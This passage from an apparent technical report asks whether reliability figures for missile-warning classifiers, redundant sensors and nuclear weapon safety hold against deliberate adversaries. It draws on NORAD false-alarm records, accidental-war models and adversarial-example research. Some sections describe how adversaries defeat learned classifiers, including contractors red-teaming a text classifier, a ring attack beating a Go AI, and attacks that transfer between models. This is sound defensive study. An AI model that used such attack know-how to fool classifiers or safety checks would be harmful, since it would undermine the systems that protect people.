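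These times measure attack effort directly. If the memoryless model held, the improved classifier would have about a 1% chance of withstanding two hours of attack by one contractor with the tool. The times may understate the difficulty, because a passage counted as a success during the attack rounds if it scored below 5%, which is easier than scoring below 0.2%. But the researchers found more blatant failures than the contractors did, partly because they searched differently.

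The low miss rate also depended on a very cautious setting, at which the classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages. That hardly matters for a story generator, which can try another sentence. An equally cautious missile-warning filter would let through about 1,600 of the roughly 6,500 events, most of them false, that operators see each month.

The classifier had 304 million weights, which is small by later standards. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to make far fewer mistakes but thought the basic problem would remain. Two years later, language models had become much more capable, but Tseng and colleagues still listed them among the systems that fail catastrophically on adversarial inputs.

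### Errors in random noise

Ford and colleagues found that average and worst-case performance are nevertheless closely related for small changes to pictures. They measured how often a classifier errs when random noise disturbs a picture, and showed that this error rate predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which separates two categories with a flat boundary. Noise pushes a picture in a random direction, but only the part of the push that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of the picture's n colour values, that part is typically about σ, while the total length of the push is about σ√n. Nearly all of the noise is therefore wasted on directions that do not matter. An adversary wastes none of it and pushes straight at the boundary. If the classifier errs on a fraction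 μ of noisy pictures, the distance to the nearest error is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For μ = 1%, that number is −2.33.

Ford and colleagues calculate this for a picture with 3,072 colour values and noise of σ = 0.1. A typical noisy picture is 5.54 away from the original, but at an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is only 0.23 away. If we extend their formula to much lower error rates, this distance grows slowly.

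| Error rate in random noise | Distance to the nearest error | The same distance spread evenly over all colour values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 | About 1 brightness level in 255 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 | About 2 levels |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 | About 3 levels |

Making the classifier ten million times more reliable in noise less than triples the distance to its nearest error. A classifier that errs on only one noisy picture in a billion would still have an adversarial example about nine times closer to the original picture than a typical noisy copy is.

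Ford and colleagues searched for the nearest errors of several picture classifiers and found them at roughly the distances that the linear formula predicts, even though neural networks do not have flat boundaries. They also applied a theorem that holds for every classifier. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of noisy pictures, where μ is below one half, then at least half of all the noisy pictures lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

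Because of this relation, developers can use noise tests, which are much easier to run than thorough attacks, to expose defences that do not work. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had reduced errors in noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 classifiers and found that adversarial training usually improves performance under random changes as well, whereas training aimed only at random changes helps much less against attacks.

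But the formula converts an error rate into a distance, not into a failure rate under attack. An adversary who can make a change of that size in the right direction can succeed every time, even when the error rate in noise is one in a billion. The distance is also only a maximum, so the nearest error may be closer. A low error rate in noise therefore does not show that a classifier is safe, although a high one does show that it is vulnerable. Ford and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, writing that classifiers will not withstand worst-case inputs until they are perfectly robust to average ones.

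The relation has exceptions too. One adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small attacks better but was no more accurate in noise. Adversarial training can even make other errors more common. It cut one network's accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast from 86% to 55%. The formula concerns small disturbances of an ordinary input, so it does not apply to the ring attack in Go, where the adversary steered the whole game into unusual positions.

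### Weighting failures by how often they occur

Another objection is that attack researchers look for the wrong failures. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021), Zhao, Huang and colleagues argue that testers waste their budget if they hunt for adversarial examples that users will almost never meet, and that they should concentrate on failures among the inputs most likely under the operational profile.

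*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021), by Zhao, Huang and others, turns this into a calculation. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells and estimates two numbers for each: the probability that an ordinary input falls in the cell, and the fraction of inputs in the cell, weighted by how likely they are, that the classifier gets wrong. Then

P(error) = the sum, over all cells, of (probability of the cell) × (fraction wrong in the cell).

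Suppose a classifier is wrong on half the inputs in a cell that receives one in a trillion ordinary inputs. That cell adds 5 × 10⁻¹³ to the error rate, so a developer concerned with accidents has more frequent errors to fix first.

The estimates assume that the available data represent future use and that each cell has a single right answer. Where a cell contains no labelled example, the method takes the classifier's most common answer in that cell as the right one, so it could miss a cell that the classifier gets mostly wrong. The demonstration used points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. An equally fine grid for small colour pictures would need more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ cells, and the researchers acknowledge that scale is a serious problem.

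The weighting is right for accidents, because haze, glare and ageing sensors produce inputs whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) surveys related methods that measure the proportion of small random changes a classifier handles correctly. Zhang and colleagues add that many applications need only keep the risk from adversarial examples below an acceptable level. This approach suits a warning system's false alarms caused by aurora or sunlight.

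An adversary who can reach the rare cell in the example could send every input there, raising the cell's weight from one in a trillion to 1. Zhao and colleagues limit their method to natural disturbances because, they explain, attackers' behaviour is hard to describe as a distribution over inputs.

### How much of this applies to missile warning

None of these experiments used infrared or radar data, which differ from pictures in some ways that favour the defender. The attackers in the picture benchmarks set every colour value exactly, but an adversary outside a warning system would have to work through noisy sensors and may be unable to produce many of the inputs that make the classifier fail.

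The number of inputs also affects how small a deliberate disturbance can be and still cause an error. The false-track filter that Sodders described scores each track on dozens of features rather than thousands of pixels. For a linear classifier with 50 features and a 1% error rate in noise, Ford and colleagues' formula puts the nearest error at about a third of the typical noise distance, compared with about one twenty-fourth for the small picture. At an error rate of one in a billion, the nearest error is almost as far away as the typical noise. For a simple classifier with few inputs, the deliberate disturbance needed to cause an error may therefore be much closer in size to random noise. Software that works directly on satellite images has many more inputs, so it gets less of this protection.

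Go resembles missile warning more closely in one respect, because the adversary altered no data and won with legal moves. Similarly, a government decides how its own missiles behave, within the limits of physics, and the warning software has to classify whatever the sensors record.

Secrecy makes such attacks much harder. The Go adversaries could query a copy of their opponent's network as often as they liked, and they learned from a vast number of games. An adversary without a stolen copy of the warning software could do neither, and rehearsing against the real system would risk discovery or war. However, an attack developed on one model sometimes works on another that the attacker has never seen, so secrecy does not protect completely. The Go win rates depend on access that an adversary might not have, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely an attack on a secret warning classifier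 would be to succeed.

The defender's rehearsals rely partly on simulated attacks, and small differences between simulated and real data can greatly change a classifier's accuracy. Ford and colleagues tested a classifier that was 57% accurate on very noisy pictures. It was only 10% accurate on the same kind of pictures saved as compressed files, although a person could hardly see the difference.

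Developers can also train adversaries against their own copy of a warning classifier. Any failure this finds is firm evidence of a weakness, provided a real attacker could produce the input. If it finds no failures, that is much weaker evidence that the classifier has none. After nine rounds of attack and defence, a version of KataGo won nearly all its games against the earlier adversaries but lost four games in five to a new one.

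## False-alarm records and redundant sensors when one attacker can affect them all

Operators compare a missile-warning classifier's output with data from other sensors. NORAD has kept counts of how often suspicious signals needed a closer look, and analysts have used those counts to estimate the probability of an accidental nuclear war. Their estimates assume that false signals arrive by chance, and the most reassuring estimates also assume that two kinds of sensor almost never go wrong at the same time.

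### The incidents of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert and an emergency command aircraft took off. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, reports that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a phone call about the attack at 3 a.m. He was about to call Carter when the warning turned out to be false. Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater, investigated the warning system. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), attributes the false alarm to simulated attack data that had entered NORAD's computers by mistake.

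At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. According to a declassified account released by the National Security Archive, the Pentagon's display showed 220 land-based missiles, all supposedly landed already.

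The cause was a faulty chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's results to the other command posts. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June while looking for its source, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

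Hart and Goldwater give three reasons why the command posts rejected the June 1980 data within minutes. The sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different things. All three clues arose because the chip failed at random. An adversary who wanted leaders to believe an alarm would try to make the data plausible and consistent, so the staff's success is weak evidence of how they would cope with deception. Hart and Goldwater also ask, but do not answer, whether the staff could have handled a real attack if stray data had come first.

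### What NORAD counted

Staff deal with a suspicious signal in up to three stages. A missile display conference links the duty officers at the command posts. If the signal still looks like a threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior officers, and a missile attack conference would bring in the president. Marsh's 1985 master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, lists NORAD's yearly totals for these conferences, and nobody had called a missile attack conference by then.

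| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The often-quoted figure of 20,784 false indications between 1977 and 1984 is probably the total number of routine conferences. The seven years in the table add up to 17,796, which would leave 2,988 for 1984, close to the totals for the years before. If so, the figure greatly exaggerates the danger, because routine conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, or with changes to the sensors. Only six of the 999 possible threats in the table led to a threat assessment conference.

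Even those six are a mixed group. Hart and Goldwater describe the four from 1979 and 1980. The simulated data caused one, and the faulty chip caused another. A third occurred when a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a missile. The fourth followed a real Soviet launch of four submarine missiles for training, one of which appeared to be on an unusual course.

The yearly totals also depend on NORAD's practices. Marsh attributes the rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet tests and new rules about when to call a conference. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of how often its computers and communications equipment produced false data. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that such errors might happen two or three times a year.

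The Soviet record is much thinner, and Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, without telling his superiors. Command centres up to the General Staff received an alarm of a Chinese attack. An army command centre called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Podvig considers even the best-known Soviet alarm, in September 1983, less dangerous than most accounts suggest, because Soviet procedures normally required leaders to wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch.

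### Turning the records into a probability of war

Marsh compared two American launch policies. Under "launch on warning", the president could fire missiles when only one kind of sensor had reported an attack. Under "launch under attack", which she describes as the policy at the time, satellites and radars both had to report it. She counted the six threat assessment conferences as false alarms and put the rate at one a year, slightly above the six in seven years shown in her table. At that rate, launch on warning could lead to an accidental war after an average of one year if the president acted on the first alarm.

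Under launch under attack, false alarms on two different systems would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which Marsh thought forces could carry out a launch order. If an alarm about land-based missiles lasts 30 minutes, the second alarm must start within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh modelled the alarms as a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate and one event has no effect on when the next occurs. The chance of a second alarm in time is then approximately

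27 minutes ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year = 0.000051.

At one alarm a year, this would happen about once in 19,467 years. For submarine missiles, which arrive sooner, Marsh calculated once in 58,400 years. She presented 19,467 years as a lower bound, but it applies only to accidental alarms because her model left out sabotage. She acknowledged that including sabotage would raise the probability.

Using NORAD's data, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott reached a far more alarming result in *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986). They estimated a roughly 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a long crisis in which the superpowers had adopted launch on warning. Much of the difference comes from the launch policy and from which events count as dangerous. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting display conferences as false alarms and assuming automatic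 retaliation if staff took too long to resolve one. Wallace and colleagues took their alarm rate from NORAD's data, so the rate could reflect deception only if somebody had already tried it and NORAD had counted the result.

The most detailed of the three models comes from Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. They also treat false alarms as Poisson processes, so an event that happens x times a year on average has a probability of 1 − e^(−xt) of happening at least once in t years. To get the rate of accidental launches, they multiply the rate of each kind of alarm by the chance that it passes every later check, then add the results. They repeat the calculation 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges.

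| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis in a given year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days |
| Possible threats per year | Any of NORAD's counts for 1977–1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences per year | None (probability 4/7) or two (3/7) |
| Average time needed to resolve a possible threat | 1 to 6 minutes, most likely 3.5 |
| Chance that leaders launch if a false alarm reaches them in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% |

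Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) gives 20.25 minutes as the most likely time US leaders would have to respond to land-based missiles under launch on warning, and 3.25 minutes for submarine missiles. If staff need 3.5 minutes on average to resolve an alarm, and resolution times follow the model's exponential distribution, about one alarm in 330 is still unresolved after 20.25 minutes, and about two in five after 3.25 minutes. That distribution describes accidental alarms, whereas an adversary would try to cause an alarm that is hard to resolve.

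The median estimate is a 0.9% chance of accidental nuclear war each year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. The interval is so wide partly because there is almost no evidence about what leaders would do. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues rely on one case, in January 1995, when Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket and President Yeltsin did not launch. From this case, their method gives an average chance of one in three that leaders would launch next time. But Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear command terminal during the incident. Without the 1995 case, the method would give one in two.

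This model includes one kind of deliberate act, a nuclear terrorist attack that the United States or Russia might mistake for an attack by the other. But Barrett and colleagues treat such attacks as random events, with a rate taken from a survey of security experts, and they do not include an adversary who deceives the sensors.

All three models can still be useful for accidents. Hellman argues in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that even an order-of-magnitude estimate of the risk of nuclear war might improve the debate. Barrett and colleagues use their model to compare safety measures, and find that keeping both countries' missile submarines far from each other's shores would cut the median from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. A rate drawn from history can support such comparisons as long as the same causes persist, but it contains no information about a deception that nobody has yet tried.

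### Two kinds of sensor

The long wait in Marsh's calculation comes from requiring both satellites and radars to report a launch, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Sunlight reflected from a cloud may look like a missile's engine to a satellite, but it gives no radar echo. NORAD's commander expresses high confidence in a warning if both kinds of sensor report a launch, and low confidence if only one does.

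Marsh estimated that radar, the second sensor, would confirm an attack 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. A submarine-launched missile could land within 9 to 12 minutes, so the president might have to decide without that confirmation.

For any two channels, A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

An engineer who multiplies the failure probabilities of channels A and B assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that a failure of A makes a failure of B neither more nor less likely. Engineers can make this assumption plausible for hardware that wears out by giving each channel its own power supply, housing and shielding. But software faults come from human reasoning, and different people often make the same mistakes.

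### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently, using a task close to missile warning. Working separately from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After every program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

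Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer works with limited precision. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and students at different universities made some of the same mistakes.

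Redundancy still helped. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that two or more of three randomly chosen programs would fail together on an average of about 37 inputs in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. A majority vote among three would therefore make failures about 19 times rarer, compared with about 640 times if the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not apply to other tasks, and their programs were short. But *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) reports that later experiments confirmed the result. The idea of writing several versions is becoming popular again because language models have made it cheap, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). If one model writes all the versions, they may well contain the same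 mistakes.

### Why tests cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli show how much depends on assuming that programs fail independently. Suppose three programs vote once a second, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the chance that a majority is wrong at some point during an hour is about one in 100 million. If nothing is known about how their failures are related, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100.

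Testers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, and in an ultra-reliable system such failures are too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, there would be about three joint failures in ten billion hours. If the true rate were one in ten million hours, testers who ran the system for 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure. They might conclude that the programs were independent, although the system was about 330 times less reliable than independence implies. Experiments can therefore disprove independence only in fairly unreliable systems, and they cannot confirm that the programs in an ultra-reliable system are independent.

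### One attacker and two channels

An adversary may deliberately make the channels fail together. Suppose two channels each fail on one occasion in 1,000. If they are independent, both fail on one occasion in a million. Now suppose that one occasion in 1,000 is a coordinated attack, which defeats both channels half the time. These attack figures are invented, purely for illustration. The chance that both channels fail becomes

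0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one in 2,000, some 500 times worse than before. Improving the channels against accidents would hardly help. If each failed by accident only once in a million occasions, both would fail by accident once in a trillion, but the total would still be about one in 2,000.

| Occasions that are coordinated attacks | Chance that both channels fail | Compared with no attacks |
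|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | – |
| 1 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6 in a million | 6 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | About 500 times |

The owner can therefore rely on the one-in-a-million figure only with good evidence that coordinated attacks are extremely rare or almost never succeed. For missed attacks, the assumption that one occasion in 1,000 involves an adversary is far too low, because there is an adversary whenever there is an attack to miss.

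Marsh's result is just as sensitive. If one false alarm in 1,000 had a cause that affected satellites and radars together, the expected wait for a double alarm would fall from 19,467 years to about 950.

### How one cause can affect several channels

Separate sensors may send their data through the same equipment. The chip that failed in 1980 was downstream of both the satellites and the radars, so extra sensors could not have prevented the false displays. Staff could recognise the displays as false because the satellites and some of the radars also sent data directly to each command post. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. The software that the Defense Innovation Unit requested in 2026 would combine many sources into one picture, so a single fault in it could affect how all of them are interpreted.

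Two learned classifiers can also share a weakness because developers trained them on the same examples. Developers have no real nuclear attack to learn from, so those building infrared and radar classifiers might both have to rely on the same simulated attack. If the simulation leaves out some kind of missile behaviour, both classifiers could be wrong about it.

Attacks can also transfer, meaning that an input designed to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues found that many altered pictures that fooled one network also fooled networks with a different design or different training pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes this to models learning similar rules when they learn the same task. A second classifier that checks the first using the same data may therefore add little protection against an attack, even if the two seldom make the same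 accidental mistakes. These findings concern pictures and do not show that a change designed to fool an infrared classifier would also fool a radar classifier, which receives a different kind of data.

### Choosing a crisis

Barrett and colleagues' inputs imply that the United States and Russia are in a crisis, on average, about one day in 640. An accidental alarm is therefore unlikely to coincide with a crisis, but an adversary can wait for a crisis before attacking. When Barrett and colleagues assume that leaders would believe a false alarm only in a crisis, their estimate of how often a terrorist attack leads to an alarm at presidential level falls from 0.0006 to 0.0000008 a year. Most of that 750-fold drop comes from the assumption that terrorists attack at random times.

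Staff also have less reason to doubt an alarm during a crisis. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 alarm to be false, thought that a surprise attack was unlikely and that a real one would involve more missiles. Podvig writes that one factor that helped officers dismiss such alarms was their expectation that nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional war. Once a crisis has begun, the same expectation makes an alarm more believable.

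The rule for confirming an attack could also weaken in a severe crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Any two of the three could justify a high-confidence warning. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already point to an attack, so a false alarm from one kind of sensor would be enough for a high-confidence warning. Blair was describing Cold War practice, and today's rules may differ.

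### What different physics is worth

Using sensors based on different physics does make an outside attacker's task harder. To fake a missile launch, the attacker would have to produce both the heat of an engine and the radar echo of a moving missile, and make them agree on time, place and direction. Such sensors are a stronger safeguard than two programs that read the same data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that an alarm would have been much more serious if radars had happened to detect unrelated missile launches at the time. Such a coincidence is unlikely to occur by accident and difficult for an attacker to arrange.

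There seems to be no public estimate of how much a second sensor channel adds to the effort of an attack, but the effort of defeating each channel roughly adds, whereas the probabilities of independent accidents multiply. If two channels each fail by accident once in 1,000 occasions, independently of each other, both fail together 1,000 times less often than either one does. If each channel would take ten person-years to defeat, defeating both would take about 20, plus the work of making the two signals agree, and less if some of the work serves for both.

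Redundant sensors also protect against only some causes of false warning. An adversary who tampers with software or communications that the sensors share does not have to imitate any physical signal. A second sensor also cannot show why a real missile was launched. The Soviet training launch in 1980 involved real missiles and led to a threat assessment conference, although no attack was under way.

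Requiring two sensors to agree can make a missed attack more likely. If each sensor misses a real launch once in 1,000 times, independently of the other, at least one of them misses about one launch in 500. An adversary has to deceive both kinds of sensor to cause a high-confidence false alarm, but has to defeat only one to prevent a high-confidence warning of a real attack. The remaining sensor could still support a low-confidence warning, and the president would have to decide whether to trust it.

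## How nuclear weapon safety and other fields separate accidents from deliberate acts

American rules for nuclear weapons set numerical limits on the probability of accidental detonation and deal with deliberate misuse separately. These rules cover the weapons and the systems that launch them, not warning software, but they show how nuclear officials use very small probabilities. Industrial plants and aircraft makers separate accidents from deliberate acts in much the same way.

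### The Walske criteria

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two nuclear bombs fell out. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the breakup and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, leaving only a low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. Sandia integrates the parts of American nuclear weapons and is responsible for the safety of the whole weapon.

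Officials had already tried to decide how much risk the public would accept. An early Defense Department study recommended a limit of one accidental explosion in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs, but one in 125 years for the less powerful atomic bombs. By the late 1960s, Weaver writes, agencies were calculating such figures in incompatible ways. Some calculated the chance that an accident would cause a detonation, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident happening. It was often unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, or a year or a weapon's lifetime.

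Carl Walske, who chaired the committee that linked the military to the Atomic Energy Commission, settled the matter in a letter of 14 March 1968. Less than two months earlier, a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons had crashed and burned near Thule in Greenland. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the two limits that Walske set on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation:

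- in normal storage and use, one in a billion over the lifetime of each weapon
- in abnormal environments, such as a fire or a lightning strike, one in a million for each accident or exposure.

Both numbers are still in force, and the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) repeated them in August. "Surety" is the official word for safety, security and control together.

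Walske's limits cover only detonations caused by malfunctioning components. They also assume that the weapon has received no input signals except specified ones, such as those for monitoring, and that nobody has yet sent the "pre-arm" signal that must precede arming. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) gives a limit of one in 1,000 for a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft once a bomb has received that signal. An adversary who managed to send it would put the weapon outside the conditions under which the one-in-a-billion figure holds, without disproving the figure.

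The one-in-a-million limit has an advantage over a failure rate because it applies to each accident, regardless of how often accidents happen. A similar figure for attacks would be the chance that an attempted attack succeeds, but that chance would depend on which attack the adversary chose.

Engineers cannot confirm either limit by testing. Wolfgang estimates that verifying a failure probability of one in a million would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would build for the weapons themselves. By the 3/n bound, it would take about three million failure-free tests at 95% confidence. Designers instead put two safety subsystems in series, each with a failure probability of no more than one in 1,000, and multiply the two probabilities. This requires the subsystems to fail independently, which Weaver cautions becomes harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.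 Accident records do not help much, because too few weapons have been in accidents to support a statistical estimate.

For this reason Sandia relies mainly on design. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) defines "assured safety" as a design that stays safe in any accident, including ones the designers did not foresee. Donnell writes that "it is impossible to test-in safety", partly because destructive tests could never cover every possible accident.

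### Stronglinks

Many early bombs had a motor-driven switch that operated when the aircraft supplied 28 volts. The crew was supposed to control that supply, but a loose wire could deliver the same voltage in a crash. Sandia's engineers also found that circuit boards and switches behaved unpredictably in fires. To convince visiting officials of this, they filled what Weaver describes as a "burned board room" with damaged parts.

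Newer weapons enclose the parts needed for a detonation in a barrier that keeps out electrical energy. A stronglink is a gate in that barrier that is built to survive severe accidents and opens only when it receives a particular sequence called a unique signal. In a fire hot enough to destroy the stronglink, a component called the weaklink should fail first and leave the weapon unable to detonate. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* adds that each weapon needs two independent stronglinks. One responds to a signal that a person must enter, and the other typically responds to the weapon's path after launch.

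*The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) describes the signal as a series of separate events, each of type A or B. The stronglink checks them one at a time, and a single wrong event locks it in the safe position. If an accident produced As and Bs at random with equal probability, the chance of matching a sequence of n events would be 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a million for 20 events.

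Spray and Cooper do not assume that accidents are random. The layout of a cable or the logic of a program can make a damaged system favour certain outputs. Nobody can work out all these biases in advance, but Spray and Cooper point out that being "unknown and unknowable" does not make them random. They therefore choose sequences that a biased source is even less likely to produce than a random source is. Suppose the correct sequence has ten As and ten Bs, and a damaged circuit produces A 90% of the time. If each event is independent, the circuit's chance of matching the sequence is 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about one in 29 billion.

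This argument is more robust than those behind most failure rates, because Spray and Cooper try to make the signal unlikely under every profile an accident could plausibly produce, not just one. The Defense Department puts the chance that a natural source activates a stronglink at "far less than one in a million".

But the figure does not apply to a person who knows the sequence and can send it, for whom the chance of a match is 1. Spray and Cooper note that the sequence is usually fixed and unclassified, because it is meant to be unlike anything in an accident, not to be secret. Protection against people comes from other measures, including guards, a rule that nobody may work on a weapon alone, and separate locks that need a code. The Department of Defense describes such locks as a way to delay unauthorized people and gives no probability that the locks will succeed.

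### Inadvertent and unauthorized launch

The rules for launching nuclear weapons also separate accidents from deliberate acts. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) has one standard for preventing "deliberate" launches without proper orders and another for preventing "inadvertent" ones. *Nuclear Weapon System Safety Assessments* (1996), a chapter of the same manual, assigns a different kind of study to each.

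| | Inadvertent launch analysis | Unauthorized launch analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Event studied | Accidental or unintentional launch or release | Deliberate launch or release before a war order |
| Approach | Usually fault trees or probabilistic risk analysis | Search for vulnerabilities in the design and its operation |
| Form of the result | May or may not include numbers | Qualitative or quantitative |
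| Access to the report | The weapon's safety review group | The same group, on a strict "need to know" basis |

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If analysts know the probability of each failure, they can calculate the event's probability. Under the 1996 rules, the safety review group used probabilistic risk assessments to judge the standards on accidents and inadvertent launch, but not the one on deliberate launch.

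An unauthorized launch analysis may also include numbers, so the split between accidents and deliberate acts is not simply one between numbers and words. The Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) describes such an analysis. Analysts map how energy and information flow through a weapon system to produce a launch, then look for points where somebody could interfere. They rate the technical feasibility of each possible attack and how likely the attacker is to finish it before anyone intervenes. They combine these ratings into risk values and compare the values with and without a proposed countermeasure.

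Such values can help a program manager decide which countermeasure to buy, but they do not measure how often attacks succeed. The Air Force treats them as provisional and revises the studies as threats and weapon systems change. It also bars the companies that built a system from doing the study. It accepts that completely removing a threat is rarely feasible or affordable.

The current Department of Defense manual, last amended in 2021, still describes the two analyses separately and matches each to its own standard. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (December 2024) kept separate standards for deliberate and inadvertent launch but expanded the security standard to cover unauthorized access "by physical or digital means". Deborah Rosenblum, a senior official quoted in the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, said that the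 standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The new wording takes effect only once the military has revised its detailed rules. In July 2026 the department, now named the Department of War, still listed the manual with its 2021 amendments in its official list, *DoW Issuances*.

The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the weapons, separates accidents from deliberate acts most explicitly. Its 2026 order requires at least two independent safeguards against every credible chain of events that could end in an accidental detonation. The chain may start with an unauthorized act, but only a "non-malevolent" one. New weapons "must" have features that prevent a detonation in an accident, but "should" have features that prevent deliberate unauthorized use. The public text gives no probability for such use, but it refers to a classified attachment that may contain one.

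The Department of Energy covers malevolent acts in a separate order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Evaluators must judge whether the controls are adequate against "credible existing and emerging threats", including attempts to tamper with parts before they reach the weapon. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the evaluation when the threats change, even if the weapon stays the same. In 2011, the National Research Council advised the department against using probabilistic risk assessment for this kind of security problem.

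### Industrial plants and aircraft

Industrial plants use two international standards whose scales look similar. The safety integrity levels of IEC 61508 depend on how often a safety function may fail. The security levels of IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, depend on the kind of attacker a system should withstand, much like the grades in Common Criteria.

| Security level | What the system should withstand |
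|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation |
| 4 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, extensive resources, the same specialist knowledge and high motivation |

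The two scales cannot be converted into each other. A controller that fails by accident less than once in 1,000 demands can still accept new instructions from anyone who reaches its network, and a well-protected controller may have unreliable hardware.

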